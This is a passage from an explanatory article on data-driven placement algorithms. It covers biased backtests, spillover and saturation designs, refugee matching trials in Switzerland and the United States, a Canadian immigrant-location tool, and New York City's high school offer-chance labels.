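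A common remedy is to split the records, using one half to choose placements and the other to train a second model that evaluates them. This works if the errors are random, because the second model's errors are then unrelated to the first's. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) proved in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that this remedy can fail when both models have the same bias.

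One of their examples has two sites. Let $t$ be 1 for a large site and 0 for a small one, and let $x$ be a characteristic that follows a standard normal distribution. A person's expected outcome is $bx$ at either site, with $b$ positive, so the choice of site makes no difference. The model has the form

$$\hat y = \beta_1 t + \beta_2 x + \beta_3 tx.$$

Nearly all past refugees went to the large site, where $x$ and $tx$ are equal, so the records reveal only that $\beta_2 + \beta_3 = b$. Modellers usually penalise large coefficients to stop estimates from swinging with every new batch of data, a technique called regularisation. Here the penalty splits the effect evenly, with $b/2$ for each coefficient. Predictions for the large site are still correct, but the model predicts $bx/2$ for the small site. For anyone with a negative $x$, the small site therefore looks better than it is. If the optimiser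 sends all these people there, the backtest shows an average gain of

$$\frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.2b,$$

although the true gain is zero. A second model trained on fresh records would make nearly the same error. Both would pass ordinary accuracy tests, because so few records come from the small site.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated refugee matching on invented data resembling that in the 2018 GeoMatch paper. Each run had 33,000 refugees for training, 1,000 for testing and 43 locations. A person's chance of finding work was the average of a personal effect and a location effect, with no interaction between them, so every way of filling the slots gave the same expected number of jobs. The 2018 paper's algorithm and evaluation method nevertheless produced estimated gains of around 60%. Two other kinds of model gave smaller false gains, though their ranking changed when the researchers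 altered the simulation. Re-evaluating the placements with models trained on resampled data, as the Annie MOORE team had done, removed most of the bias for one kind of model, some of it for another and none for the third.

The problem extends well beyond refugees. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from 2015 to 2024 in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. All but two relied on predictions to evaluate the decision, and 35 used the same model they had used to make it.

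The simulation proves that the method can report a large gain where none exists. It doesn't prove that the real gains were false, as Bastani and colleagues themselves stress. They sent their critique to the GeoMatch team before publishing it, and the team re-estimated the American gains with methods that rely less on predictions. One of these, inverse probability weighting, uses only refugees whom officers happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. If $A_i$ is person $i$'s actual location, $g_i$ the algorithm's choice, $\pi_i$ the probability of the actual placement and $Y_i$ the outcome, the estimated employment rate is

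$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_{i:\,A_i = g_i} Y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i:\,A_i = g_i} 1/\pi_i}.$$

This formula uses only observed outcomes, so overestimates can't inflate it. But it can count only the few people who happened to be sent to the recommended location. With 43 equally likely locations, that would be about 23 out of 1,000 refugees.

On the original data, where 33.7% of refugees had found work, the old method estimated a gain of 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting estimated 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. A mixed method, which corrects the predictions using real outcomes, estimated 9.6 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 23.6. On newer data, estimates from these methods and their variants ranged from 1.6 to 19.7 points.

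Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse didn't drive the original results. The evidence favours their conclusion, since all the estimates are positive and most are statistically significant. But the methods reuse data on the same refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and the intervals are too wide to distinguish a modest gain from a very large one.

### Groups that would have done worse

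An average gain can also hide losses for some groups. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) defines matching as harmful to a pool of refugees if fewer of them would have found work under it than did under past practice. A backtest that only adds up predictions can't detect this harm, because the optimiser always chooses the placement with the highest predicted total.

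The simulation covered 5,000 pools of 100 refugees, with ten American states as destinations. The prediction model was built to overstate everyone's chances by 60% in half of the states and understate them by 60% in the others. To represent past practice, the simulation took the best possible placements and shuffled some share of them. The table gives the percentage of pools that matching would have harmed.

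| Share of past placements shuffled | Flawed predictions | Flawed predictions, corrected | Perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 69% | 0% |
| 25% | 55% | 45% | 24% |
| 50% | 41% | 34% | 14% |
| All | 16% | 16% | 6% |

Matching did the most damage where officers had already been placing people well. Part of the harm is bad luck, as the last column shows. Some pools happened to do unusually well under past practice, and even an algorithm that knew everyone's true chances of success would have broken up some of their successful placements.

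Lee and colleagues build the correction from past pools, whose outcomes are known. They leave everyone who found work in place and rematch only the others, so the number of people employed can't fall. They then calculate the smallest change to the predictions that would have made the optimiser choose this arrangement, and train a neural network on many such changes to adjust the predictions for new pools. The correction helped when past practice contained useful knowledge and made no difference when past placements were fully shuffled. Switzerland's old procedure, which ignored employment prospects, was closer to the fully shuffled case.

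The study used only synthetic data, and errors of 60% are severe, so its percentages don't estimate harm in any real programme. The guarantee for past pools also assumes that people who found work would still have found it after others moved in around them.

### When many people move at once

Inverse probability weighting makes the same assumption. It uses real outcomes, but they come from refugees who looked for work while the old procedure placed everyone else.

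In the two-town example, a backtest of advice that sends all 100 newcomers to A would use the recorded 0.62 chance of being in work there and predict 62 people in work, 16 more than without the advice. The advice would actually leave 16 fewer people in work than without it, because the recorded chance holds only while about 20 people go to A.

A randomised trial avoids selection and the winner's curse, because chance decides who gets the treatment and the researchers count real jobs. But a small trial can give the same wrong answer about use at scale. If researchers pick one of the 80 people bound for B and send her to A, her chance of getting a job rises by about 20 percentage points. This estimate is correct for her and about right for the whole population, since the 20 people already in A lose 0.08 jobs between them and those left in B gain almost the same number. Multiplying 20 points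 by 80 people gives 16 extra jobs, but moving all 80 reduces the total by 16.

In a larger trial within the same two towns, the treated people change the outcomes of the comparison group. If half of the 80 people move, both groups have a 0.46 chance of finding work, and the trial shows no effect. If three-quarters move, the treated group's chance is ten percentage points lower than the comparison group's. The estimated effect of the same advice therefore depends on how many people take part.

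Keeping the groups' slots separate solves only part of this problem. The Swiss trial gave each group its own quotas, but both groups looked for work in the same cantons.

### Direct, spillover and total effects

Researchers who study spillovers therefore define effects for a given share of people treated. Let $s$ be the share of the 80 who receive advice to go to A, and suppose all of them follow it. Let $Y(1,s)$ be the average chance of work for those who get the advice and $Y(0,s)$ the average for the rest of the 80. Following definitions that Hudgens and Halloran published in 2008 and that *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) sets out,

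$$\text{direct effect} = Y(1,s) - Y(0,s),$$

$$\text{spillover effect} = Y(0,s) - Y(0,0),$$

$$\text{total effect} = Y(1,s) - Y(0,0).$$

The direct effect is the difference in outcomes between people with and without advice when the share of people who get advice stays fixed. The spillover effect is how other people getting advice changes the outcome of someone who gets none. The total effect is the sum of the two, which is the difference between a person's outcome when they and others get advice and their outcome when nobody does.

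In the two towns, $Y(1,s) = 0.62 - 0.32s$ and $Y(0,s) = 0.42 + 0.08s$. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Share advised | Direct effect | Spillover effect | Total effect | Change in people in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +10 | +2 | +12 | +2 |
| 50% | 0 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| 75% | −10 | +6 | −4 | −6 |
| 100% | no comparison group | no comparison group | −12 | −16 |

The spillover here is positive because people without advice stay in B, which gets less crowded. At a share of 50%, all 80 people are four points better off than if nobody had received advice, but the number in work hasn't changed because the 20 people who were going to A anyway have each lost 16 points. A trial that followed only the 80 would look like a success, so researchers also need to measure outcomes for people outside the trial who compete for the same jobs.

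### Randomising the share of people treated

A saturation design estimates these effects by randomising twice. Researchers first divide the population into separate markets, such as towns or commuting areas, and randomly assign each market a share of people to treat. They then choose at random who gets the treatment within each market. Some markets usually have a share of zero. With, say, ten markets at each of 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%, researchers can make several comparisons:

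- Treated and untreated people in markets with the same share show the direct effect at that share.
- Untreated people in markets with a positive share, compared with people in markets at zero, show the spillover effect.
- Treated people, compared with people in markets at zero, show the total effect.
- Everyone in markets with a positive share, including people outside the trial, compared with everyone in markets at zero, shows what the policy does overall.

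Governments usually care most about the last comparison. But as *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) points out, the overall effect is defined only for a particular way of assigning treatment. No one could have predicted the loss of six jobs at 75% from an overall effect of zero at 50%.

Philipson proposed randomising in two stages in 2000. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) argues that two stages aren't strictly necessary, because researchers can identify spillovers from any experiment in which every possible assignment has some chance of occurring. But in a market of several hundred people, tossing a coin for each person almost always treats close to half of them, so researchers who want to see what happens when 10% or 90% are treated have to set those shares deliberately.

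*Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi, 2022) notes that more common experiments are special cases of the saturation design. An ordinary individual trial treats the same share of people in every market, while a trial that randomises whole markets treats everyone in some and nobody in others. Whole-market randomisation is the most direct way to test use at full scale, but it leaves no untreated people in the treated markets, so researchers can't tell how much of the result is due to spillovers. It also gives little information about partial adoption. A trial in Chile gave advice to whole school markets, while the Danish test of job-search advice varied the share of jobseekers who received it.

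### The price of using whole markets

Randomising by market rather than by person requires far more people for the same precision, because local events such as a factory closing affect everyone looking for work in the same market. Suppose a trial covers 20 markets of 500 people each, and 2% of the variation in employment lies between markets. A comparison between markets is then about as precise as one based on 900 unrelated people, even though the trial has 10,000.

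Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* that the more a design can reveal about spillovers by varying the share of people treated, the less power it has to detect the average effect of treatment. If there are no spillovers, the design loses this precision for no benefit, and Cai and colleagues proved that one of the two simpler designs is then best for estimating a difference in averages. Researchers therefore have to judge how likely spillovers are before they have any data on them.

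Having few markets also makes it hard to tell an effect from chance. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026) developed tests for this situation in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*. If treatment has no spillovers, untreated people would have had the same outcomes whatever share of their market was treated. Researchers can therefore reshuffle the shares among the markets and check how often the difference in untreated people's outcomes is as large as the one observed. But with three markets at each of two shares, there are only 20 ways to assign them, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in 20.

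Liu and colleagues applied their tests to an experiment in Malawi that varied the proportion of schoolgirls offered cash transfers in each area. The tests on the untreated girls found nothing significant at the 5% level. In simulations based on the same experiment, a conventional regression too often rejected limits on the size of spillovers when those limits were true.

All these comparisons assume that spillovers stay within each market. Liu and colleagues also assume that only the number of treated people in a market matters. Both assumptions can fail in labour markets. An extra nurse and an extra cook compete with different people, and either may commute to a neighbouring town. If newcomers in a treated town take jobs in an untreated one, employment falls in the comparison group and the advice looks better than it is. More of this competition would stay within larger markets, but a country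 has fewer of them to randomise.

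## Refugees and immigrants: matching people to local labour markets

Cooks who settle in the same town compete for the same kitchen jobs, so an algorithm that ignores competition can predict that more people will find work than the town has jobs for. Refugee matching started with this kind of algorithm. *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) proposed choosing the placements with the highest sum of predicted chances of finding work, where each family's chance depends only on the family and the place.

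### A sum of separate chances

The 2018 algorithm counts a family as a success if at least one member finds work, and it sends each place as many families as that place actually received. Its objective is additive because a family sent to a given place adds the same amount to the total regardless of who else is sent there.

The backtests predicted large gains in employment. For the United States, the researchers trained their models on refugees who had arrived since 2011, then reassigned 919 people who had arrived in the third quarter of 2016 and had no ties to a particular place. The predicted employment rate after 90 days was 48%, about 41% higher than the actual rate of 34%. For Switzerland, they reassigned 888 people who had arrived in 2013, and the predicted employment rate at the end of the third year was 26%, about 73% higher than the actual rate of 15%. In the American test, the predicted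 rate was higher than the actual rate in nearly every location, including those where employment was already high.

The slot limits kept the number of arrivals in each place realistic. When Bansak and colleagues loosened them slightly in the American data, letting the algorithm send more cases to some places and fewer to others, the predicted gain grew. But the additive objective is least trustworthy when those numbers change, because the models learned each place's employment rate from data with past numbers of arrivals.

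### Three models of competition

Within months, Gölz and Procaccia (2018) raised the best-known objection in *Migration as Submodular Optimization*. They accepted the additive assumption as reasonable for refugee resettlement at the time, but expected it to fail if governments used the same method on a larger scale, especially for labour migration. Their example is Israel, where about 331,000 Jews from the former Soviet Union arrived in 1990 and 1991. A disproportionate number were engineers and doctors, more than the labour market could absorb.

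Their alternative objective is a function $f$ that takes a set of person–place pairs and returns the expected number of people in work. The function is submodular if, for any set $S$ contained in a larger set $T$, and any pair $(i,\ell)$ outside $T$,

$$f(S \cup \{(i,\ell)\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{(i,\ell)\}) - f(T).$$

In words, sending person $i$ to town $\ell$ adds at least as many expected jobs to the smaller set of placements as to the larger one. With the additive objective, the two sides are always equal.

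The example of two towns and 100 newcomers satisfies this condition, because each further arrival adds less to the total than the one before. But it breaks another of Gölz and Procaccia's conditions, that an extra person never lowers the total. In town A, the expected number of people in work falls once more than 88 go there. The fall is a quirk of the straight-line formula, since a town is unlikely to lose jobs just because one more person applies for them.

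Gölz and Procaccia wrote down three ways in which competition might work:

- In the *retroactive-correction model*, each newcomer either qualifies for work in their profession or fails to, with a probability that depends on the person and the town. A function that flattens out as numbers grow then converts the number who qualify into the number employed. In the simplest version, everyone who qualifies gets a job until the jobs run out.
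- In the *interview model*, newcomers with the same profession look for work in random order. Each applies for the remaining vacancies one by one, with the same chance at each, and takes the first job they can get.
- In the *coordination model*, chance decides whether each newcomer suits each individual job. Somebody with a full view of the town, such as a very good employment office, then fills as many jobs as possible.

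Suppose a town has two kitchen jobs, and any cook has a 0.6 chance of suiting each one. If there is only one cook in town, that cook finds work with probability $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. For the correction model, assume each cook has a 0.84 chance of qualifying. The table shows how much each additional cook increases the expected number of jobs filled.

| | Additive | Correction | Interview | Coordination |
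|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cook | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Second cook | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Third cook | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Total in work | 2.52 | 1.93 | 1.78 | 1.84 |

The additive objective counts 2.52 cooks as employed when there are only two jobs. The other models give fairly similar results for the third cook but not for the second. In the correction model, cooks don't compete until more of them qualify than there are jobs. In the interview model, the second cook already has a lower chance of finding work, because the first has probably taken one of the two jobs, leaving only one to apply for. An employment office can reduce this effect by moving the first cook to the other job if the first suits both jobs and the second suits only one.

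### A greedy algorithm and its guarantee

Standard software solves the additive problem exactly, even for large caseloads. Nobody has a practical method for finding the best placement under a general submodular objective, so Gölz and Procaccia use a greedy algorithm. It starts with nobody placed and repeatedly adds the person–place pair that raises the objective most, without revising earlier choices, until no permitted pair is left.

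This can lead to a worse placement even without competition. For Amina, Yusuf and Leila, the greedy algorithm starts with the largest number in the table and sends Amina to Norton (0.60). It then sends Leila to Lakeby (0.40), which leaves Hillam for Yusuf (0.20). The total is 1.20, while the best placement gives 1.40.

A theorem from 1978 limits how bad the result can be. The problem has two sets of constraints, since each person can go to only one place and each place has limited slots, and in that case the greedy total is at least a third of the best possible total. Gölz and Procaccia extended the theorem to objectives that an analyst can only estimate. If the estimates are within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the truth and at most $k$ people get a place, the guaranteed share is

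$$\frac{1}{3 + \dfrac{4\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,k}.$$

The guarantee weakens quickly as errors grow. With 100 people, it is 29% if estimates are within 0.1% of the truth and 14% if they are within 1%. These are worst cases, and greedy algorithms usually come much closer to the best solution in practice.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Migrant Resettlement by Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, improved on the greedy method with an algorithm that can revise earlier placements. It keeps a collection of possible placements and varies them at random, for instance by swapping two people's towns. When the objective is known exactly, the algorithm is guaranteed to achieve at least a fraction of the best possible value, and that fraction is between a third and a half, depending on a setting in the analysis. In simulations of the interview and coordination models, it also put more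 people in work than the greedy algorithm.

To estimate how much an agency would gain from taking competition into account, Gölz and Procaccia simulated 100 newcomers from two professions and distributed 100 jobs randomly among the towns, giving each town as many slots for newcomers as it had jobs. The greedy algorithm beat additive optimisation in nearly every run, often by 10% or more. Its advantage grew when jobs were scarce or there were more professions. It shrank when the additive method was already close to the maximum, and in a few runs with highly specialised towns the additive method did slightly better.

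These figures probably overstate the greedy method's advantage over the additive one. Each simulated newcomer had the same underlying chance everywhere, so there were no good fits between people and places for the additive method to find. In the correction model, it couldn't distinguish a town with one engineering job from a town with ten. The simulated gain therefore comes largely from knowing where the vacancies are. An additive model trained on real records would learn some of this, because earlier engineers would have done worse where engineering jobs were scarce.

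But it could learn this only from records that include people's occupations, and these are hard to find. Gölz and Procaccia looked for data to measure competition and found none that were suitable. An OECD database of immigrants didn't include their fields of study or previous occupations. Germany's long-running household survey had the right details, but it covered too few migrants, spread over too many places. At least one major American resettlement agency didn't record occupations at all. So the three models show how competition could affect a placement algorithm, but we can still only guess how large the effects are in any real labour market.

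### Compatriots as competitors and contacts

A newcomer may also find work through people who came before. Somebody from the same country who already works in a hotel knows when it is hiring and can recommend them. Several European governments nevertheless spread refugees out, partly because of a common worry that living among compatriots slows integration. Martén, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019), in *Ethnic networks can foster the economic integration of refugees*, tested this in Switzerland, where the authorities assign refugees to cantons. Refugees sent to places with many compatriots found work at higher rates than similar refugees elsewhere.

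The effect was modest. In their report on the Swiss trial, Bansak and colleagues summarise it as a rise of about 0.3 percentage points in the chance of having a job after three years for every 10% more compatriots. If each further 10% had the same effect, doubling the network would add about two points.

An effect like this would undermine submodularity. The tenth person from a country may add more expected jobs to a town than the first, because the first nine can pass on tips to the tenth, who may in turn help them. The greedy algorithm would then lose its guarantee. It might also scatter people who would have done better together, since it places one person at a time without counting the help that the first arrival could give later ones.

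Evidence from Germany suggests that the number of compatriots near an asylum seeker matters less for his employment than whether they have jobs. Stips and Kis-Katos (2020), in *The impact of co-national networks on asylum seekers' employment*, used German welfare records from 2010 to 2016, when about 3% of male asylum seekers had a job. The number of other asylum seekers from a man's country in the same county made no clear difference to his chance of work. But his chance rose with the number who had jobs and fell with the number who didn't.

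Stips and Kis-Katos relate this to a model by the economist Lori Beaman, in which people with jobs pass on job offers to unemployed members of their network. A large group of new arrivals at first makes it harder to find work, because more people compete for the same tips. As the newcomers find work, they start passing on tips themselves, so the effect fades and can reverse. Studies of the same town could therefore report congestion after one year and a benefit after several.

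The German result has two limits. The records covered people still receiving asylum benefits, so they missed the recognised refugees who had been in the country longest and probably had the most useful contacts. The method also compared nationalities within the same county and year, so it would not detect an effect of new arrivals that made it equally hard for everyone in a county to find work. Even finding no effect of compatriots therefore wouldn't show that a town can take in any number of refugees without making work harder to find.

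*Ethnic Enclaves, Self-employment, and the Economic Performance of Refugees* reports a similar contrast for self-employment in Sweden. Refugees were more likely to become self-employed within five years if more of their compatriots in the municipality had businesses, but the number of compatriots alone had no effect. A typical difference between municipalities in compatriots' business ownership (one standard deviation) raised the chance by about two percentage points, a large effect in a group where only 4.5% earned any business income. Another German natural experiment, *The effect of co-ethnic social capital on immigrants' labor market integration*, found little evidence that social networks had a causal effect.

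Only the Swiss study gives much support to the idea that the number of compatriots nearby helps in itself. The German and Swedish findings are compatible with the Swiss result if compatriots in Switzerland were more often in work. They may well have been, since nearly half of refugee households in the later Swiss trial had a job after three years. This complicates algorithmic placement because the benefit of sending someone to join compatriots depends on how those compatriots are doing at the time, which depends partly on where the algorithm sent people before.

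### The Swiss trial

The 2018 paper ended with a call for a randomised trial, and the same team ran one with the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration from January 2020 to June 2023. Bansak and colleagues believe it is the first randomised trial of algorithmic refugee matching. It covered people who had received protection under Switzerland's fast-track asylum procedure and whom the authority could send to any canton. Just over half came from Afghanistan and a quarter from Turkey. Their average age was 28, and 16% were women.

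When an officer entered a case, which could be one person or a family, the computer recommended a canton. For a randomly chosen half of cases, the recommendation came from GeoMatch, and for the rest it was drawn at random from the available slots. Neither officers nor refugees knew which method had picked the canton, and officers followed about 97% of both kinds of recommendation.

The two groups drew on separate but identical quotas. For example, half of a canton's trial slots for Afghans were reserved for people placed by the algorithm and half for people placed at random. Neither group could use up the other's slots, so both were spread across cantons almost identically. The largest difference in any canton's share was 0.8 percentage points.

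The researchers had planned to analyse 2,000 cases, and they used the first 2,000 with three years of employment records. The main outcome was the share of those 36 months that the adults in a case spent in work.

| Outcome | Old procedure | Effect of GeoMatch, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work, all cases | 22.3% | +2.2 | 0.05 to 4.3 |
| Share of months in work, placed 2022–23 | 22.3% | +3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
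| At least one adult in work in month 36 | 47.7% | +5.2 | 1.1 to 9.2 |
| At least one adult ever in work | 60.9% | +2.3 | −1.6 to 6.1 |
| One job lasting six months or more | 40.2% | +5.6 | 1.5 to 9.6 |

The main effect is a relative gain of about 10%, or roughly three extra weeks of work per adult over three years. The baseline is low because refugees in Switzerland work very little at first. In the comparison group, adults were employed for only 7% of the first year. The two groups did equally well during that year, but a gap then opened and was widest at the end of the follow-up.

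Most of the benefit seems to have come from steadier work. GeoMatch had no clear effect on whether anyone in a family ever had a job, but it raised the share of families in which someone kept one job for at least six months. It also raised the share with an open-ended contract by 4.5 percentage points.

The interval for the main result only just excludes zero. When the researchers counted each adult separately instead of averaging within families, the estimate was 1.95 points and the interval, −0.10 to 4.01, included zero. They had registered their main outcome in March 2023, before they received any employment data, so they can't have chosen it because it looked good. The plan didn't include month 36 as an outcome or a separate analysis of 2022–23, so those stronger results deserve somewhat less weight. They are still plausible, because finding work takes refugees years and the researchers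 had warned in the plan that models trained before the pandemic might fail during it. For people placed in 2020 and 2021, the estimates were indistinguishable from zero.

On balance, the trial is good evidence that matching helped, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect. The pooled data are compatible with an effect of half a point or of four points.

### How the gain compares with the backtests

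The original Swiss backtest predicted a gain of 11 percentage points in employment at the end of the third year. The closest figure from the trial is for individual adults in month 36, when 44.8% of the comparison group had a job and GeoMatch added 4.6 points. This is a little over 40% of the predicted gain. The interval around the trial estimate, 0.8 to 8.5 points, excludes the predicted 11.

The drop is much larger in relative terms, from a 73% gain to about 10%, mostly because the baselines differed. Only 15% of the refugees in the backtest had a job at that stage, against 45% in the trial's comparison group, so even a full 11-point increase in the trial would have been a relative gain of only 25%.

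The trial tested a more restricted policy than the backtest did, so the shortfall does not measure how much the backtest exaggerated. In the backtest, each canton received its usual number of cases but could receive any mix of nationalities, so the algorithm could send French-speaking Africans to French-speaking cantons and place people near compatriots. Earlier Swiss research found that placing people where they already spoke the local language more than doubled their employment over the first five years. The trial's nationality quotas ruled out most such placements. The trial software also had fewer facts about each person, placed cases one at a time as they arrived, and could rearrange only the half of the caseload that belonged to its own group.

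The supplement to the trial report contains a fairer comparison. Bansak and colleagues calculated the gain that the deployed models predicted for the actual placements. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, when conditions resembled the training data, the models predicted a gain of 3.0 points, and the observed gain was 3.9 (interval 1.1 to 6.7). The models evidently did not overpredict the gain in those years, although with so wide an interval the trial could not have detected a moderate overprediction. The models also predicted a gain for 2020 and 2021, but none appeared.

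### Separate quotas in a shared labour market

Both groups had the same number of people in each canton, so the gain must come from which people went where. This is the right test for a method meant to find good fits between people and places.

The quotas don't stop the two groups from competing for the same jobs once they have arrived. Imagine a canton where ten refugees from each group look for kitchen work and restaurants have eight vacancies. If the old procedure placed both groups, each would get four jobs. Suppose instead that the algorithm places one group and chooses people who speak the canton's language. Restaurants hire five of them, leaving three jobs for the comparison group. The trial would show a gain of 20 percentage points, but the total would still be eight jobs, as it would if the algorithm placed all twenty refugees.

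More generally, suppose GeoMatch gives its group $G$ extra jobs per 100 people, and a share $d$ of those jobs would otherwise have gone to the comparison group. With groups of equal size, the trial measures a difference of $D = G(1+d)$, because it counts each displaced person twice, once as a gain and once as a loss. The real increase in refugee employment is $G(1-d)$, or

$$D\,\frac{1-d}{1+d}.$$

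For the 4.6-point effect in month 36, displacing one person for every five extra jobs would cut the real gain to 3.1 points.

$d$ was probably small. A gain of 4.6 percentage points among 1,083 adults is about 50 more people with jobs. Zurich, which receives 18% of placements, would account for about nine of them, arriving over three and a half years. They were competing with everyone else who wanted work in Zurich's restaurants and cleaning firms, and the comparison group made up a tiny fraction of those jobseekers. Displacement within the trial could matter more if refugees got most of their jobs through a few local programmes with limited places, but the employment records don't show whether they did.

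If the 50 displaced anyone, it was therefore mostly people outside the trial, such as earlier refugees or other residents looking for similar work. Such displacement doesn't distort the comparison between the two groups, but it does reduce the benefit to society. The cost-benefit calculation values each extra month of work at 1,950 Swiss francs to the state, mostly in support it no longer has to pay. This gives a return of about 27 to 1 on running costs of 50 francs per adult, leaving out the cost of developing the tool. The return would be lower if some refugees took jobs that other refugees on support would have had, because the state would still be supporting those others.

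Spillovers might also have worked in the opposite direction. A refugee who found work thanks to a good placement could have told a compatriot in the comparison group about a vacancy. That would have raised employment in both groups and made the algorithm look less useful than it was. The German finding about employed compatriots makes this plausible, but the trial can't separate this effect from displacement.

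If Switzerland used the algorithm for everyone, the quotas would still stop it from overfilling a canton the way the forecast overfilled town A. But the algorithm might indirectly gather people with similar skills in one place by assigning them according to age, language or family size.

Bansak and colleagues expect a less constrained version to do better. Using the whole caseload rather than half would give the software more combinations to choose from, with little extra risk of congestion. Other changes would weaken the protection that the quotas provide. Without nationality quotas, the algorithm could place compatriots together in groups, and the effects would depend on whether those groups find work. Choosing municipalities instead of cantons would allow closer matches with local employers, but a dozen extra kitchen workers could be too many for a small town, though they would make no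 difference in a canton. The evidence that one refugee's placement doesn't affect another's job prospects is strongest under the constraints that most limit the gains.

A saturation design could measure these spillovers, but Switzerland is a poor place for one because it has only 26 cantons and they receive very different numbers of refugees. Of every 1,000 placements, Zurich receives 179 and Appenzell Innerrhoden receives two.

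### A voluntary tool without quotas in Canada

Canada's Express Entry system admits around 100,000 skilled immigrants a year, and most of them choose where to live. The decision helper that Ferwerda and colleagues designed for them uses nearly the same prediction method as GeoMatch, but its basic design does not limit how many people it can point to the same place.

The models used the records of 203,290 people who arrived between 2012 and 2017 outside Quebec. They predicted what an immigrant would earn in each of 52 economic regions in the first full calendar year after arrival. The researchers then applied them to 17,640 people who arrived through Express Entry in 2015 and 2016. About 78% of this group had settled in the four most popular regions, which contain Toronto, Vancouver, Calgary and Edmonton, compared with 44% of the general population. For the people who chose Toronto, that region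 ranked only about 20th on average by predicted income. Across the country, the chosen region's average rank was 26.5, the same as if people had chosen at random.

Nobody knew how many people would follow advice to go elsewhere, so the simulation varied the adoption rate. It assumed that people with low incomes would be more likely to follow a recommendation, since high earners had probably moved for a particular job. It estimated which regions each person would accept from the choices of earlier immigrants with similar backgrounds. Each simulated user then saw the three acceptable regions with the highest predicted incomes, and those who took the advice picked one at random.

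| Adoption rate | Acceptable regions | Average gain, everyone | Average gain, followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $1,100 | $10,600 |
| 15% | 25 | $3,400 | about $22,700 |

The gains are in Canadian dollars a year, for a group that earned $49,900 on average. A gain of $22,700 from moving to another region is hard to take at face value. Many early Express Entry immigrants already had job offers, which can make the regions they moved to look better than they are. Ferwerda and colleagues argue that selection is unlikely to explain gains of this size, because their models include detailed data on education, occupation and experience. But they couldn't exclude people with job offers from the training data without losing a large part of the early cohorts.

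In the second scenario, about 15% of the people who had chosen one of the four biggest destinations would have gone elsewhere, mostly to middle-sized regions. Ferwerda and colleagues describe this shift as mild, and it fits the Canadian government's wish to spread immigration more widely, but it is less mild for the places that receive these people. If 100,000 people a year behaved like the simulated group, nearly 12,000 who would otherwise have chosen the four biggest destinations would go elsewhere each year. About a fifth of the group worked in computing, so some middle-sized cities could gain several hundred programmers at once.

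The simulation assigns each of them the income that the models predicted from past arrivals, as if nobody else had moved. Ferwerda and colleagues acknowledge that giving many people with the same profile the same advice could lower incomes by saturating the local market. It could also raise them, because skilled workers often earn more where many others work in the same field. For example, several hundred programmers might fill all of a city's vacancies, or their arrival might lead a software company to open an office there. The researchers add that economic immigrants are a small part of most local labour markets, which is more reassuring for Toronto than for a city that had attracted few of them before.

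Their main answer is that if a region stopped being a good match, the models would learn this from later records and the tool would stop recommending it. But the models need income data from the first full calendar year after arrival. For someone who arrives in March 2027, that year is 2028, and the figure would be available only after the year had ended and the tax authority had processed the return. In the meantime, at least two more cohorts would have received the old advice.

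The other answer is to add quotas for each region, which the design allows. This would make the Canadian tool more like the Swiss one, although it would still depend on an estimate of how many people will follow its advice. It would also have to show some users a region that is not their best, and it is unclear from the simulations how much of the $3,400 would remain.

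## New York City: recommending schools without overfilling them

Following high school advice in New York is voluntary, as it is with the Canadian tool, but each program has a fixed number of seats and the city publishes how it ranks applicants. Researchers can therefore simulate what would happen if thousands of students followed the same advice, which is much harder for a labour market.

*The high school hunt* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that about 68,000 eighth-graders applied to high school last year, and 58% got an offer from their first choice. Building a list of schools takes a lot of work. *'Hunger Games' vs. 'hidden gems'* (Gould, 2026) describes a Brooklyn mother, Cathy Griffith, who toured 27 schools in six weeks. Her daughter Lucy's lottery number put 86% of applicants ahead of her. Griffith had expected to ask what she wanted from a school, but had to start by asking which schools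 would take Lucy.

### How the city computes a chance of an offer

The High, Medium and Low labels are meant to help answer Griffith's question. The city developed them with Clemence Idoux and Viola Corradini, affiliates of MIT's Blueprint Labs, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Education Department developing tool to help applicants gauge high school admissions* (2024).

NYC Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer* explains that economists calculated the labels by re-running the previous year's match 1,000 times, each time with a small change to reflect natural variation in applications. For every combination of student characteristics, they counted how many runs ended in an offer from each program. Only characteristics that a program uses to rank applicants affect its label. Many selective programs, for example, admit students in groups by their grades and use lottery numbers to decide within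 a group.

The thresholds for High (99%) and Low (1%) are shares of the 1,000 runs. Students in between get Medium, and about half of them should receive an offer. Programs that hold auditions or set their own assessments have no labels.

Suppose a program has 100 seats, and 250 students from the top grade group compete for them, none of whom got into a program they ranked higher. Let a student's lottery position be the share of applicants ahead of her, so Lucy's is 0.86. If the 250 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cutoff is 0.40. Suppose the small changes in the re-runs move the cutoff between 0.30 and 0.50. A student with a position below 0.30 gets in almost every time and sees High, while a student above 0.50 sees Low.

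### How a High rating becomes false

The re-runs account for chance variation around last year's applications, but not for students applying differently because of advice. More re-runs wouldn't fix this, because they would all start from the same lists. NYC Public Schools says on the page that it doesn't know how the labels will affect families' decisions. The labels could shift demand even without recommendations, since every applicant sees them and the application website warns students who list no program rated High.

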